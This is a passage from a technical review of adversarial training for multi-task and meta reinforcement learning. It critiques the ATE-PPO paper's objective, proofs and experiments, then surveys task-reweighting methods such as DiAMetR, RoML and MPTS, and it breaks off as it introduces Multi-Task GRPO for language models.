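$$\hat Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \gamma^i \big(r_t(s_i,a_i) + \alpha_2 \log q(z\mid a_i, s_i^H) + \alpha_3 H[\pi(\cdot\mid s_i,z)]\big)\Big]$$

where $s_i^H$ is the window of recent states and the three $\alpha$ values are weights. The term with $q$ works much like DIAYN's reward for recognisable skills, because the agent earns more when its behaviour makes the embedding easy to guess.

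Hausman and colleagues tried this on a point that could earn the same reward at any of four goals around it. With an embedding made of random binary digits, the agent learned to reach all four. With a normally distributed embedding, it found different routes, but only to two of the goals. A second experiment used four task labels, two of which belonged to the same task. The encoder learned nearly identical distributions for those two, so it represented them as essentially one skill.

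### Two phases of training

ATE-PPO alternates between attacking the embedding and repairing the damage:

1. The algorithm freezes the policy and updates the encoder to lower the agent's return, while keeping the embedding informative about the task.
2. The encoder and the policy then train together to raise the return again.

The encoder is therefore the whole adversary in the first phase and part of the agent in the second. Kumar and colleagues take one adversarial encoder step for every $k$ policy steps, because they expect the encoder to overfit if it is trained to completion against a frozen policy. They also set the adversary's learning rate five to ten times lower than the agent's, because they want the embedding to change slowly enough for the policy to stay close to its best response.

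The text describes the encoder and policy learning together in the second phase, but the pseudocode freezes the encoder and trains only the policy. This matters because an encoder that is still training can undo the adversary's change and restore the old vectors, so the policy need not learn anything, whereas with a frozen encoder the policy has to learn what the new vectors mean.

Both phases use one objective, which the adversary minimises and the agent maximises. It starts from TE-PPO's objective with $\alpha_1$ set to $\alpha$, and subtracts further entropy terms:

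$$O = \hat Q - \alpha\big[H(z) - H(z\mid t) + H(t) - H(t\mid z)\big]$$

Each pair of terms in the bracket is the mutual information between embedding and task, $I(z;t)$, which is high when the embedding reveals the task and zero when it reveals nothing. The entropy $H(t\mid z)$ is awkward to compute, since $z$ is itself a function of $t$, so Kumar and colleagues replace the second pair with a copy of the first. This gives the form that they use in practice:

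$$O = \hat Q - \alpha'\, I(z;t), \qquad \alpha' = 2\alpha$$

Kumar and colleagues also derive a version that reuses stored experience, which would help on a real robot, where new episodes are hard to collect. It multiplies each stored step by a factor that shrinks when the current encoder would have been unlikely to produce the stored embedding. An adversary that moves the embeddings would therefore make much of the stored experience useless. They cap the encoder's standard deviation at 0.2. If the adversary moves a task's mean by 0.6, a stored embedding at the old mean gets a factor of about 0.01 at the first step and 0.0001 by the second, even if the policy's action probabilities have not changed. They report experiments only for the PPO version, so the results do not show how serious this problem would be.

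### Does the adversary hide the task or reveal it?

Minimising the objective increases the mutual information, because the bracket has a minus sign in front of it. This matches the aims Kumar and colleagues list, which are for the embeddings to spread widely overall and cluster tightly for each task. However, they describe the weight $\alpha$ as a trade-off between deceiving the agent and "minimizing the entropy terms", which could be misread as saying that the adversary removes information about the task.

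A small example shows why the sign matters. Suppose there are two equally frequent tasks, "go left" and "go right". The frozen policy goes left when $z = -1$ and right when $z = 1$, and earns 1 for reaching the correct goal and 0 otherwise. The table compares three encoders, with $\alpha' = 2$ and TE-PPO's entropy and inference terms left out:

| Encoder | Average return | Information | Return − 2 × information | Return + 2 × information |
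|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct vectors | 1 | 0.69 | −0.39 | 2.39 |
| Swapped vectors | 0 | 0.69 | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| Same vector for both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the printed formula (fourth column), the adversary minimises its loss by swapping the two tasks' vectors, so the agent always goes the wrong way even though its embedding still identifies the task perfectly. With the opposite sign (last column), the best attack would give both tasks the same vector. No policy could recover from that without a change to the encoder, because the policy has no other way to tell the tasks apart. The printed formula therefore makes more sense than the prose around it, since the agent can still learn to recover from a swap.

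The table also shows a problem in the second phase. If the agent trains both the encoder and the policy to maximise the same expression, its best choice in the fourth column is to encode both tasks as the same vector. This halves its return but removes the information, and at any weight above 0.72 it scores higher than the correct encoder. The agent's phase would then destroy the task information that the adversary's phase had preserved. The code may avoid this by using TE-PPO's own loss for the encoder in the second phase, or a very small weight, but the published objective does not.

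### What the convergence argument covers

Kumar and colleagues offer two propositions to show that the min-max problem has a sensible solution. The first takes a fixed encoder and bounds the value that the policy can reach. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$,

$$\hat Q \le \frac{R_{\max} + \alpha_3 \log |A|}{1-\gamma}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The second proposition requires $\alpha$ to be larger than this bound. The information term can then outweigh everything else, and the objective has a negative minimum.

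With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 100 plus the entropy part, so $\alpha$ must exceed 100 and $\alpha'$ must exceed 200. Five equally frequent tasks carry at most $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ units of information. The information term can therefore reach about 322, while the discounted reward can't exceed 100. For an adversary with this weight, the agent's return would matter less than the information term.

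The experiments probably did not meet this condition. Kumar and colleagues list their settings in detail but give no value for $\alpha$, and none of the listed loss weights is above 0.05. If the encoder's entropy weight on the robot tasks, 0.02, served as $\alpha'$, then perfect information about five tasks would change the objective by only 0.03. The entropy part of the bound also uses the number of possible actions, which is infinite for their agents because the actions are continuous. For actions within fixed limits, the volume of the allowed range could replace this number, but the proof does not make that substitution.

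The proof also has a deeper limitation. To find the adversary's best encoder, it replaces $\hat Q$ with the upper bound, which is the same for every encoder. This makes the return a constant in the adversary's problem and leaves only the information term to optimise. The proposition therefore describes an adversary that makes tasks easy to tell apart, and does not cover one that lowers the return.

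A return-lowering adversary of this kind seems to have little power in the long run anyway. If the policy is flexible enough to learn any code and has time to respond fully to each new encoder, the agent can still reach its best possible return as long as the vectors distinguish the tasks, because the environment has not changed. In the example, a policy that learns to go right on $-1$ and left on $1$ has completely neutralised the swap. In the method of Pinto and colleagues, by contrast, a push on the robot's foot still makes walking harder after the robot has learned to expect it. If ATE-PPO helps, the benefit probably comes from what the agent experiences during training rather than from a harder final problem.

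### Mutual information is not the divergence in the proof

Kumar and colleagues write that the two mutual-information terms add up to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $z$ and $t$. This step in the derivation changes the meaning of the objective. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and, measured in bits, at most 1.

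The two readings can give opposite results. If an encoder copies the label into the embedding, the embedding and the label have the same distribution, so the divergence between them is 0. But the embedding also identifies the task with certainty, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. The proof relies on the first reading to conclude that the adversary will avoid this trivial encoder, while the tractable loss uses the second and gives the same encoder the best possible score on information.

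The correct link is that mutual information equals a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence between the tasks' embedding distributions, $p(z\mid t=1)$, $p(z\mid t=2)$ and so on. For five equally frequent tasks, its maximum is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, not 1 as in the proof. With this correction, the information term clearly serves to push the tasks' embeddings apart. But it would no longer rule out copying the label, so the proof would need a new argument.

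The correction also works against one of the method's goals. Kumar and colleagues want tasks with a similar structure, such as turning a doorknob and screwing a cap on a bottle, to share skills, but the correction pushes the embeddings apart. In Hausman and colleagues' experiment with four task labels, two of them for identical tasks, an encoder that gives the identical tasks one shared vector carries 1.04 units of information, and one that separates them carries 1.39. ATE-PPO's adversary would gain from the separation even though both tasks need the same behaviour. The policy can still learn to act the same way on two different vectors, but the objective does not encourage this sharing.

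### Is the attack just a kind of noise?

Kumar and colleagues argue that when $\alpha$ is large enough for the information term to take priority, training part of the agent to lower the return merely acts as implicit noise, though they acknowledge that training it to fail may seem odd. Noise can help a network by preventing it from relying on overly precise inputs. A policy that has to cope with small adversarial changes to a task's vector may learn to behave sensibly over a wider region of the embedding space, which might later help it with a new task whose vector falls in that region.

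However, a directed attack can still be optimal when the information term has a large weight. The swapped encoder in the example does the greatest possible damage and loses no information, so it remains the adversary's best choice at any positive weight. The return can also dominate the adversary's gradient despite a large weight. Suppose the means of two tasks lie 2 apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single draw already identifies the task almost perfectly, so moving the means further apart adds almost no information. The gradient of the information term is then close to zero, and the return determines which way the vectors move.

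In practice, the adversary takes small steps from vectors that already work. To swap two vectors, it would have to move them past each other, which would give the policy time to respond. The attacks in the experiments may therefore have been mild. Mild attacks would fit the paper's description better than its theory does, but they would result from slow learning and a short adversary phase, not from a large $\alpha$.

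Researchers could settle much of this by moving the encoder's weights in a random direction after each round, by the same distance the adversary would have moved them, and then training the agent as usual. If this version did as well as ATE-PPO, the benefit would come from disturbing the embedding, and the adversary would be unnecessary. If it did clearly worse, that would be good evidence that the direction of the attack matters. Kumar and colleagues report no such comparison, but they have published their code, so another group could add one without rebuilding the method.

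### Results in simulation

Kumar and colleagues mainly compare ATE-PPO with TE-PPO, in three environments. In PointMass, a point has to find goals around its starting place. In a version of 2D navigation, the agent must pass through a narrow corridor before heading for one of five goals, so it gains nothing from turning towards its goal too early. The third, MT5, consists of five robot-arm tasks from Meta-World: pushing an object, opening and closing a window, and opening and closing a drawer. They chose these five because most involve pushing.

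They then gave the agents trained on MT5 ten more rounds of training, without an adversary, on each of four new tasks. The table gives averages over five random seeds. The PointMass results appear only as curves, which show a higher return for ATE-PPO.

| Test | Measure | TE-PPO | ATE-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | Return | −170.03 ± 47.98 | −102.39 ± 44.44 |
| MT5, five training tasks | Success rate | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.08 |
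| Push Wall, new task | Return | 2.54 ± 0.02 | 2.69 ± 0.18 |
| Coffee Button, new task | Return | 37.21 ± 0.82 | 80.91 ± 2.80 |
| Push Back, new task | Return | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Faucet Open, new task | Return | 474.41 ± 269.73 | 584.29 ± 237.43 |

ATE-PPO is ahead on every line. The most impressive result is on MT5, where the success rate doubled and some runs reached 0.6. In 2D navigation, the agent's total penalty fell by 40 per cent. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, that gap is about 2.3 standard errors, which suggests a real difference but is far from conclusive with so few runs.

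The transfer results are much less even. ATE-PPO's average gain over the four new tasks is 38.44 points, but Coffee Button and Faucet Open account for 99.9 per cent of it. The gains on Push Wall and Push Back are 0.15 and 0.04. An average of raw returns means little here because the tasks' rewards are on such different scales. The gain on Faucet Open, about 110 points, is the largest but the least certain. It is less than half of either method's spread and, on the same assumption about the spreads, only about 0.7 standard errors. Coffee Button is the only new task with a large and consistent improvement.

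That pattern is a little surprising, because Push Wall and Push Back are the new tasks most similar to the training task of pushing, so better pushing skills should have helped there first. Perhaps ten rounds were too few for either agent to make progress on them. Kumar and colleagues say that the agents had not trained long enough to solve the new tasks perfectly, and they report returns instead of success rates, so it is unclear whether any agent ever completed a task. Training a third agent from scratch for the same ten rounds would have shown how much of either score came from the earlier training.

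Hausman and colleagues used a stricter procedure for new tasks, freezing the policy and training only a new network that chose an embedding for each state. An agent that then solves a task must have combined skills it already had. With Kumar and colleagues' further training, an improvement could also come from policy weights that happen to be a better starting point, so it would be hard to tell what the embedding contributed.

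### Two agents with different settings

Kumar and colleagues write that ATE-PPO improved on TE-PPO "using common parameters across both experiments". Their tables of settings show otherwise:

| Environment | Setting | TE-PPO | ATE-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMass | Agent's learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| PointMass | Size of the embedding | 2 | 4 |
| PointMass | Mini-batch size | 32 | 64 |
| 2D navigation | Agent's learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
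| 2D navigation | Mini-batch size | 32 | 64 |
| MT5 | Agent's learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

In the first two environments, ATE-PPO's agent used a learning rate five to ten times that of TE-PPO's, with the same number of training rounds. The higher rate alone could produce a better return after a fixed amount of training. On MT5, TE-PPO had the higher rate, which might have made it less stable. The adversary may still have had an effect, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The most obvious missing baseline is TE-PPO with ATE-PPO's settings, which would also have been the easiest to run.

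There is also no comparison with an ordinary multi-task PPO agent that receives the label directly, a meta-RL method such as MAML or PEARL, or another adversarial method. TE-PPO's success rate of 20 per cent on five tasks leaves a lot of room for improvement. The single policy that Zhang and colleagues trained on ten Meta-World tasks succeeded 82 per cent of the time. The task sets, algorithms and amounts of training differ, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but ATE-PPO's 41 per cent is clearly not close to the limit of what one network can do on tasks of this kind.

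### Neglected tasks and untested attacks

An agent that always solved one of five tasks and never solved the others would have an average success rate of 0.20. A rate of 0.41 would fit an agent that solves two. Kumar and colleagues do not give success rates for each task, but one of their analyses suggests that the agent learned some tasks better than others. They measured how much the return on each task depends on the embedding, found almost no effect for pushing and for opening the drawer, and concluded that the agent had prioritized the other tasks.

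If that is right, ATE-PPO left two of its five training tasks more or less unlearned, which adversarial training over many tasks is supposed to prevent. The objective allows this because the adversary lowers the average return over all tasks. It can lower that average a lot by disrupting a task that the agent performs well, but not by disrupting one that already fails. Such an adversary may therefore make the agent practise mostly the tasks it is already best at. AdMRL tends to do the opposite because it searches for the task with the highest regret.

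The experiments also did not test whether the finished agents, once frozen, could withstand a new encoder trained to mislead them or a limited error added to their embeddings. Such a test would need to limit how far the embeddings can move, because no policy can resist a complete swap when the embedding is its only information about the task. The published evidence covers learning speed on the training tasks and transfer to a few new ones.

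Kumar and colleagues write that the model seems "counter-intuitive and difficult to train". On MT5, success rates also varied much more between ATE-PPO runs than between TE-PPO runs, with a spread of 0.08 against 0.01. Part of this difference is expected, because TE-PPO rarely got beyond one task, so its success rate had little room to vary. Still, a user who trained a single ATE-PPO agent could get a success rate well below the average.

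### Measuring the diversity of the embeddings

Kumar and colleagues also claim that the adversary leads to more diverse skills. To measure diversity, they treat the embeddings of the tasks as the edges of a box with slanted sides and calculate its squared volume. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the embeddings, this is

$$\text{vol}^2 = \det(AA^\top)$$

For two tasks with embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the box is a square of area 1. If the second vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead, it points in nearly the same direction as the first, and the squared area falls to 0.36. The reported values favour ATE-PPO everywhere:

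| Environment | TE-PPO | ATE-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PointMass | 5.88 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.87 × 10⁻² |
| 2D navigation | 0.197 | 0.813 |
| MT5 | 4.99 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.95 × 10⁻⁸ |

Most of these differences are misleading. A box with five independent edges needs at least five dimensions, and the embeddings on MT5 have only four. Its true volume is zero for both methods, whatever the encoder has learned, just as three arrows on a flat sheet of paper enclose no volume. The tiny numbers in the last row are almost certainly rounding errors.

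PointMass has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues list four tasks there, with goals at the top, bottom, left and right. TE-PPO's embedding had two dimensions, so its volume also had to be zero, while ATE-PPO's had four dimensions, so its volume could be positive. The huge ratio between the two scores results from these settings and is not evidence about the adversary.

In the remaining environment, 2D navigation, both embeddings had four dimensions, so the volumes for the five tasks that Kumar and colleagues report should also be zero. However, their analysis of this environment discusses only three goals, and three embeddings can have a positive volume. If they used those three, ATE-PPO's squared volume really was about four times as large. Even this is weak evidence, because the measure depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every coordinate of three embeddings multiplies the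 squared volume by 64 without making the tasks easier to tell apart or the skills more varied. The measure can also miss useful differences, as in the left-right example, where the vectors $-1$ and $1$ separate the two tasks perfectly but enclose no area because they lie on one line.

A second analysis measures how each coordinate of the embedding affects the return by setting that coordinate to a chosen value and the others to their averages. On PointMass, one of ATE-PPO's four coordinates had almost no effect, and Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent learned only the minimum number of skills. An unused coordinate doesn't show that, because even a single coordinate can distinguish any number of skills by taking different values. Hausman and colleagues' test with two identical tasks addressed the question better, since they knew in advance how many skills the agent needed.

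The averages are also a weak point. If opposite goals have the vectors $-1$ and $1$, their average is 0, which may not correspond to any behaviour the agent has practised. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is very coarse. They applied the analysis only to ATE-PPO, so it can't show that the adversary reduced the number of skills or made them easier to interpret. The PointMass trajectories give only limited support to the exploration claim. If each of the four labels has its own goal, an agent that visits all four goals may be following its labels rather than discovering several solutions to one task.

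### How new was the idea?

In the abstract of *Rethinking Learning Dynamics in RL using Adversarial Networks*, Kumar and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, they were the first to propose adversarial training for multi-task reinforcement learning that "requires no manual intervention or domain knowledge of the environments". The claim would be wrong without the quoted condition, because AdMRL trained an agent against an adversarial choice of tasks in 2020 and adGAN trained MAML on generated false observations in 2021. Both are meta-RL methods, but the abstract also mentions meta-RL. The paper's reference list includes neither method.

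The condition excludes AdMRL, which needs a reward formula, and Pinto and colleagues' method, which needs hand-picked points of contact. Kumar and colleagues themselves mention the points of contact, and the comparison is fair because changing a task embedding requires no knowledge of feet or torsos.

The adGAN method has a stronger case, because it seems to meet any definition of "no manual intervention" loose enough to include ATE-PPO. Its generator selects which numbers to change and uses the same settings in every environment. Limiting the size of the changes may require knowing what sensor error is plausible, but ATE-PPO also depends on human choices, such as the training tasks and the loss weights.

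ATE-PPO differs from both in its point of attack. Its adversary works in any environment where the agent uses a learned task embedding and needs no access to the simulator's physics or the reward formula, so it is easy to add to an existing agent. This point of attack also limits what the adversary can train for, since it can only confuse the agent about which known task it is facing and cannot present a harder or unfamiliar one.

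## 2022 to 2026: giving hard tasks more weight in training

ATE-PPO's adversary interferes with the agent's estimate of which task it faces. A simpler kind of adversary changes only how often each task comes up in training. It needs a set of tasks and a record of the agent's performance on each, but no access to the physics, the sensors or the agent's network.

### Weights that rise where the agent fails

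Give each task $k$ a weight $z_k$, its share of training, so that the weights add up to 1. The game is then

$$\max_\theta \; \min_z \; \sum_k z_k J_k(\theta)$$

Against a fixed agent, the adversary's best reply is to put all the weight on the task with the lowest return. To make it move gradually, the algorithm keeps a score $\xi_k$ for each task and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, $z_k = e^{\xi_k}/\sum_j e^{\xi_j}$. Write $\bar J = \sum_j z_j J_j$ for the weighted average return. Its derivative with respect to $\xi_k$ is $z_k(J_k - \bar J)$. The adversary wants to lower $\bar J$, so it steps the other way:

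$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, z_k\,(J_k - \bar J)$$

A task with a below-average return gains weight, and a task with an above-average return loses it.

Suppose an agent solves task A in 90 per cent of attempts, task B in 50 per cent and task C in 10 per cent. The best possible rates are 90, 90 and 10 per cent, so the agent can improve only on B. The adversary starts with equal weights and uses $\beta = 5$. The agent's success on B rises to 60 per cent between the two updates. The table also shows the same rule with regret as the measure of weakness.

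| | Weights by return (A, B, C) | Weights by regret (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| After update 1 | 15%, 29%, 56% | 25%, 49%, 25% |
| After update 2 | 7%, 14%, 79% | 18%, 63%, 18% |

When the adversary weights tasks by return, nearly four fifths of training soon goes to a task on which the agent can learn nothing, and B's share falls by more than half. The max-min objective does not penalize this. It counts only the worst return, which is 0.1 here, so an agent whose success rate on A and B had dropped to 10 per cent would score as well as one that solved both 90 per cent of the time. Weighting by regret shifts training to B, but calculating regret requires the best possible success rates, which people rarely know. Most practical methods therefore use returns or losses and restrict the adversary.

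### Policies for several sizes of shift

One restriction is a limit on how far the adversary may move the mix of tasks. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate policy for each of several limits and choose among the policies at test time. For a limit $\epsilon$, the objective of their method, DiAMetR, is

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi, i)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(p\,\|\,q) \le \epsilon$$

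Here $p$ is the original mix, $q$ is the adversary's mix, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For $n$ equally frequent training tasks it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{1}{n\,q_i}$$

The divergence becomes infinite if any $q_i$ is zero, so the adversary can never drop a task. Ajay and colleagues used 200 training tasks and nine limits on the divergence, from 0 to 0.4. The adversary can raise the share of the hardest tenth of tasks from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent at the smallest nonzero limit, 0.05, and to about 52 per cent at 0.4.

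Training repeats three updates. The agent, an RL²-style recurrent policy, learns on the current mix of tasks. The adversary then shifts the mix towards tasks with low returns. Last, the algorithm adjusts the divergence penalty, raising it if the mix has moved past the limit and lowering it otherwise. The objective is written with regret, but these updates use returns, so an impossible task would still gain weight, up to the limit.

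Ajay and colleagues show why a single policy with the largest limit is not the safest choice, using the search problem from Gupta and colleagues' minimax argument. In that problem, an agent whose exploratory episodes end at goal $g$ with probability $\pi(g)$ needs $1/\pi(g)$ episodes on average to find it. If the goals follow the distribution $q$, the average search takes $\sum_g q(g)/\pi(g)$ episodes, which is smallest when $\pi(g)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{q(g)}$.

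Take 100 goals, of which 50 are common in training and 50 are rare, with the rare ones making up 1 per cent of training tasks. In use, their share turns out to be 10 per cent. The formula gives these search times:

| Share of rare goals the policy prepared for | Average episodes to find the goal |
|---|---|
| 1% (no shift) | 104 |
| 10% (the actual shift) | 80 |
| 50% (all goals equally likely) | 100 |

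Preparing for too large a shift slows the search almost as much as preparing for none, because the agent spends many episodes looking in unlikely places. If the training mix had contained no rare goals, the unprepared policy would never visit them, so its search time would be infinite.

### Choosing the level at test time

The agent isn't told how far the test tasks have shifted, so DiAMetR treats choosing among the nine policies as a bandit problem, like finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each trial runs one policy for a meta-episode, which in most environments is two episodes of the same task. The agent picks the policy by Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible average returns for each policy, draws one value from each range and runs the policy with the highest draw. Policies that do badly are therefore run less and less often. After 250 meta-episodes,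 the agent uses the chosen policy on new tasks from the same distribution.

Ajay and colleagues describe the rule a little differently, as picking each policy with a probability proportional to its estimated return. Under that rule, two policies with returns of 0.9 and 0.6 would split the trials 60 to 40 forever, so they probably ran the standard rule. Either way, the procedure assumes that the shift stays fixed and that 250 practice runs are feasible.

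The experiments tested DiAMetR on a four-legged robot, a point moving in wind, a gripper that has to find an object and an arm that pushes a block. They compared it with three meta-RL methods: RL², VariBAD, which keeps a running estimate of the current task, and HyperX, which adds a bonus for exploring. DiAMetR matched or beat all three on the training mix of tasks and on every shifted mix, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. The results are reported as curves over four random seeds.

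Some of these shifts went beyond the range of the training tasks, where there were no tasks to reweight. For those, DiAMetR learned a model of the rewards or dynamics, which the adversary used to generate new tasks. Ajay and colleagues built knowledge of the environments into this model, such as the fact that the reward depends on the distance to one target, and a general-purpose model did worse. Even within the training range, there were sometimes very few tasks to reweight. For the four-legged robot, training goals followed an exponential distribution with a mean distance of 0.2, and the most distant test goals lay between 0.65 and 0.7, so only about two of 200 training goals would fall in that ring.

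To make the comparison fair, Ajay and colleagues let the other methods train for 250 meta-episodes on the test tasks. This hardly changed their performance, which is unsurprising given that their original training took 37,500. DiAMetR only had to pick one of nine finished policies, which is much easier than retraining one. It also had more training in total, because each of its policies for the four-legged robot used about 15 million steps.

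The ablations are more useful because they compare DiAMetR's own policies. Choosing the level at test time generally beat fixing it in the middle, and fixing it at the maximum hurt performance when the shift was small, as the theory predicts. But when the robot was rewarded at every step for its distance to the goal, a fixed middle level did as well as one chosen at test time, and DiAMetR's lead over the other methods shrank. Choosing the level therefore seems to matter most when rewards are rare and the agent has to search for them.

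In another variant, each policy specialised in its own narrow band of shifts. This variant reached a success rate of almost 1 when the test goals lay in separate rings, but did no better than RL² when they filled a whole disc. A person still has to guess the shape of the shift, even if the agent can find its size.

### The average over the worst tasks

Greenberg and colleagues restrict the adversary through the objective. They maximise the tail average over tasks,

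$$\max_\theta \; \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(J_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the worst fraction of tasks that counts. This is the same as letting the adversary multiply any task's share by at most $1/\alpha$. For the worst twentieth of tasks, the cap is a factor of 20. In the three-task example, an average over the worst two thirds gives B and C half the weight each, so the hopeless task cannot take B's share.

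In ordinary reinforcement learning, training on a tail average is known to risk a biased gradient. Suppose a car's drives usually return 10, but the worst tenth end in crashes that return 1 or 2. A policy-gradient method makes actions more likely if their return beats a baseline, which is often the prediction of a value network. When all drives count, the choice of baseline doesn't bias the result, because drives that return 10 raise the probability of good driving more strongly than any crash raises the probability of crashing. A tail method discards the good drives, so with a baseline of 0, both kinds of crash look like successes and the update makes crashing more likely. The only baseline that avoids the bias is the return at the edge of the tail, here 2, which rules out the value networks that most modern algorithms use.

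Greenberg and colleagues prove that this bias disappears when the tail consists of tasks. The agent can change how likely it is to crash, but not how likely it is to meet an icy road. A tail of tasks also includes every drive on the icy road, good and bad, so the baseline term still averages to zero. The set of worst tasks changes during training, but when one task replaces another in the tail, both have the same average return, so the swap has no first-order effect.

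The proof assumes that the algorithm knows each task's average return. In the experiments, CVaR-ML, the direct version of the method, ran each sampled task once per update and kept those with the lowest returns. A task could therefore be selected through bad luck, which brings back some of the bias that the theorem removes. CVaR-ML failed to learn in all the HalfCheetah environments. Greenberg and colleagues suspect its small effective batch, since training on the worst 5 per cent of tasks discards the rest of the data. The noisy selection may also have contributed.

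### A sampler that finds the tail

Their main algorithm, RoML, avoids the waste by learning where the hard tasks are and drawing more of them. It works on top of an existing meta-RL method and needs a family of distributions over the task parameters, with an adjustable setting $\phi$. One round goes as follows:

1. It draws a batch of tasks, most from the current distribution $D_\phi$ and a fixed share (a fifth in the robot experiments) from the original one.
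2. The agent trains on the whole batch.
3. The algorithm estimates which return marks the edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$ under the original distribution. If it has been drawing heavy robots four times as often as the original would, each heavy robot counts as a quarter of a task.
4. It selects the tasks at or below this cutoff. If these make up less than a fifth of the batch, it selects the worst fifth instead.
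5. It refits $\phi$ to the selected tasks, with the same corrections for oversampling.

Repeating these steps is called the cross-entropy method, and it moves the sampler towards the tail. The cutoff in step 4 determines where the sampler stops. Once many tasks in the batch lie below the original cutoff, the algorithm uses them all, so the sampler spreads over the tail instead of closing in on the single worst task. Noise in the returns affects only which tasks are chosen later, because the agent learns from every run.

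In a small navigation problem, an agent can reach its goal by a short bridge over an abyss or by a long detour, and rain makes the bridge slippery. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. With RoML aimed at the worst 1% of tasks, the agent took the detour, and its average return stayed competitive.

The larger experiments covered 18 pairings of a robot task family with a base method, each run with 30 random seeds. The table shows some of the results. "Tail" is the average over the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks, and "body" means that mass, head size and damping all vary.

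| Task family and base method | Tail, base | Tail, RoML | Mean, base | Mean, RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah mass, VariBAD | 1072 | 1259 | 1558 | 1581 |
| HalfCheetah body, VariBAD | 835 | 935 | 1616 | 1582 |
| HalfCheetah velocity, VariBAD | −202 | −184 | −82 | −95 |
| Humanoid mass, VariBAD | 1283 | 1378 | 1645 | 1580 |
| Ant body, VariBAD | 1365 | 1368 | 1476 | 1472 |
| HalfCheetah mass, PEARL | 1115 | 1186 | 1726 | 1553 |
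| HalfCheetah body, PEARL | 800 | 808 | 1655 | 1437 |

RoML raised the tail average in all 18 cases while keeping the base methods' own settings, which is strong evidence that the effect is real. The gain ranged from 17 per cent on HalfCheetah mass to almost nothing on Ant body. The mean return rose in five cases and fell in the rest. With VariBAD the trade-off was usually reasonable, but with PEARL on HalfCheetah body the mean fell 13 per cent while the tail average rose only 1 per cent.

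PAIRED, the regret method from 2020, had a tail average of only 438 on HalfCheetah mass. Its mean of 662 was less than half of VariBAD's, so it had not learned to run well on ordinary tasks either. So the comparison is weak evidence about whether regret or the tail average is the better target.

A further test replaced the sampler with a naive one, which recorded the worst five of the first 100 tasks, and the agent then trained only on those. On three of four task families, the tail average was lower than that of VariBAD with no adversary. An untrained agent fails at most tasks, so its early failures are a poor guide to what it will find hard later, and five tasks are very few to train on. An adversary of this kind has to keep updating its estimate of which tasks are hard.

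RoML requires control over the training tasks and a known original distribution. The chosen family of distributions also limits which tasks the sampler can favour. For target speeds, Greenberg and colleagues used Beta distributions with parameters $2\phi$ and $2-2\phi$. Except in the uniform case, the density of these distributions rises steadily towards one end of the range, so the sampler can favour fast targets or slow ones, but not both at once or a difficult band in the middle. Tasks with no natural order, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, don't fit such a family without further work.

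### Predicting difficulty before simulating it

RoML needs a hand-chosen distribution. A more direct approach is to test the agent on many candidate tasks and train on those where it does worst, but testing takes a lot of computation. To train on ten tasks from the worst tenth, an algorithm has to run the agent on about 100 tasks and discard 90 of the results. For a meta-RL agent, each run includes adapting to the task.

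*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of these runs with predictions. The method, MPTS, records the parameters of each training task and the agent's loss after adapting to it. A small generative network learns from this record to predict the loss on any other task and the uncertainty of that prediction. Each round, MPTS makes these predictions for a large pool of candidate tasks and selects those with the highest sum of predicted loss and uncertainty. The agent runs only the selected tasks, and MPTS adds the results to the record.

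The uncertainty term makes MPTS explore. Suppose it predicts a loss of 5 for one task, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and a loss of 4 for another, with an uncertainty of 2. If loss and uncertainty have equal weight, the totals are 5.2 and 6, so MPTS picks the second task. If that task turns out to be easy, the prediction improves and MPTS moves on to other tasks.

To train on ten tasks from a pool of 100, MPTS needs ten real evaluations per round, while the standard method needs 100. The pool can also be much larger, because a prediction takes almost no computation. The method depends on old losses remaining informative as the agent changes. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough update probably preserves the tasks' order of difficulty, but concede that selecting tasks by prediction biases the gradient. They report better results than earlier robust methods on the hardest tasks and on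 tasks outside the training range, with much less interaction with the environment. Learning was faster only in some cases. Their experiments included meta-RL, robots with randomised physics and image classification.

When the task parameters are continuous, picking the highest totals can fill a batch with nearly identical tasks. If the agent struggles most at a target speed of 6.9, for example, the top ten candidates may all lie between 6.8 and 7. *Fast and Robust* (2025) instead draws one random set of plausible losses from the predictor, which provides exploration without a separate uncertainty term, and then searches for a subset of tasks that are both hard and different from one another.

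Predictions reduce the computation needed to find hard tasks, but MPTS would still choose an impossible task repeatedly, because its loss is always high. Requiring variety in the batch would limit that task's influence on training, much as the cap on weights does in a tail average.

### Worst-task training for language models

Reinforcement learning is also a standard way to improve the reasoning of language models, and the training mix often covers quite different subjects. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial task weights to this setting. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. GRPO then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely.

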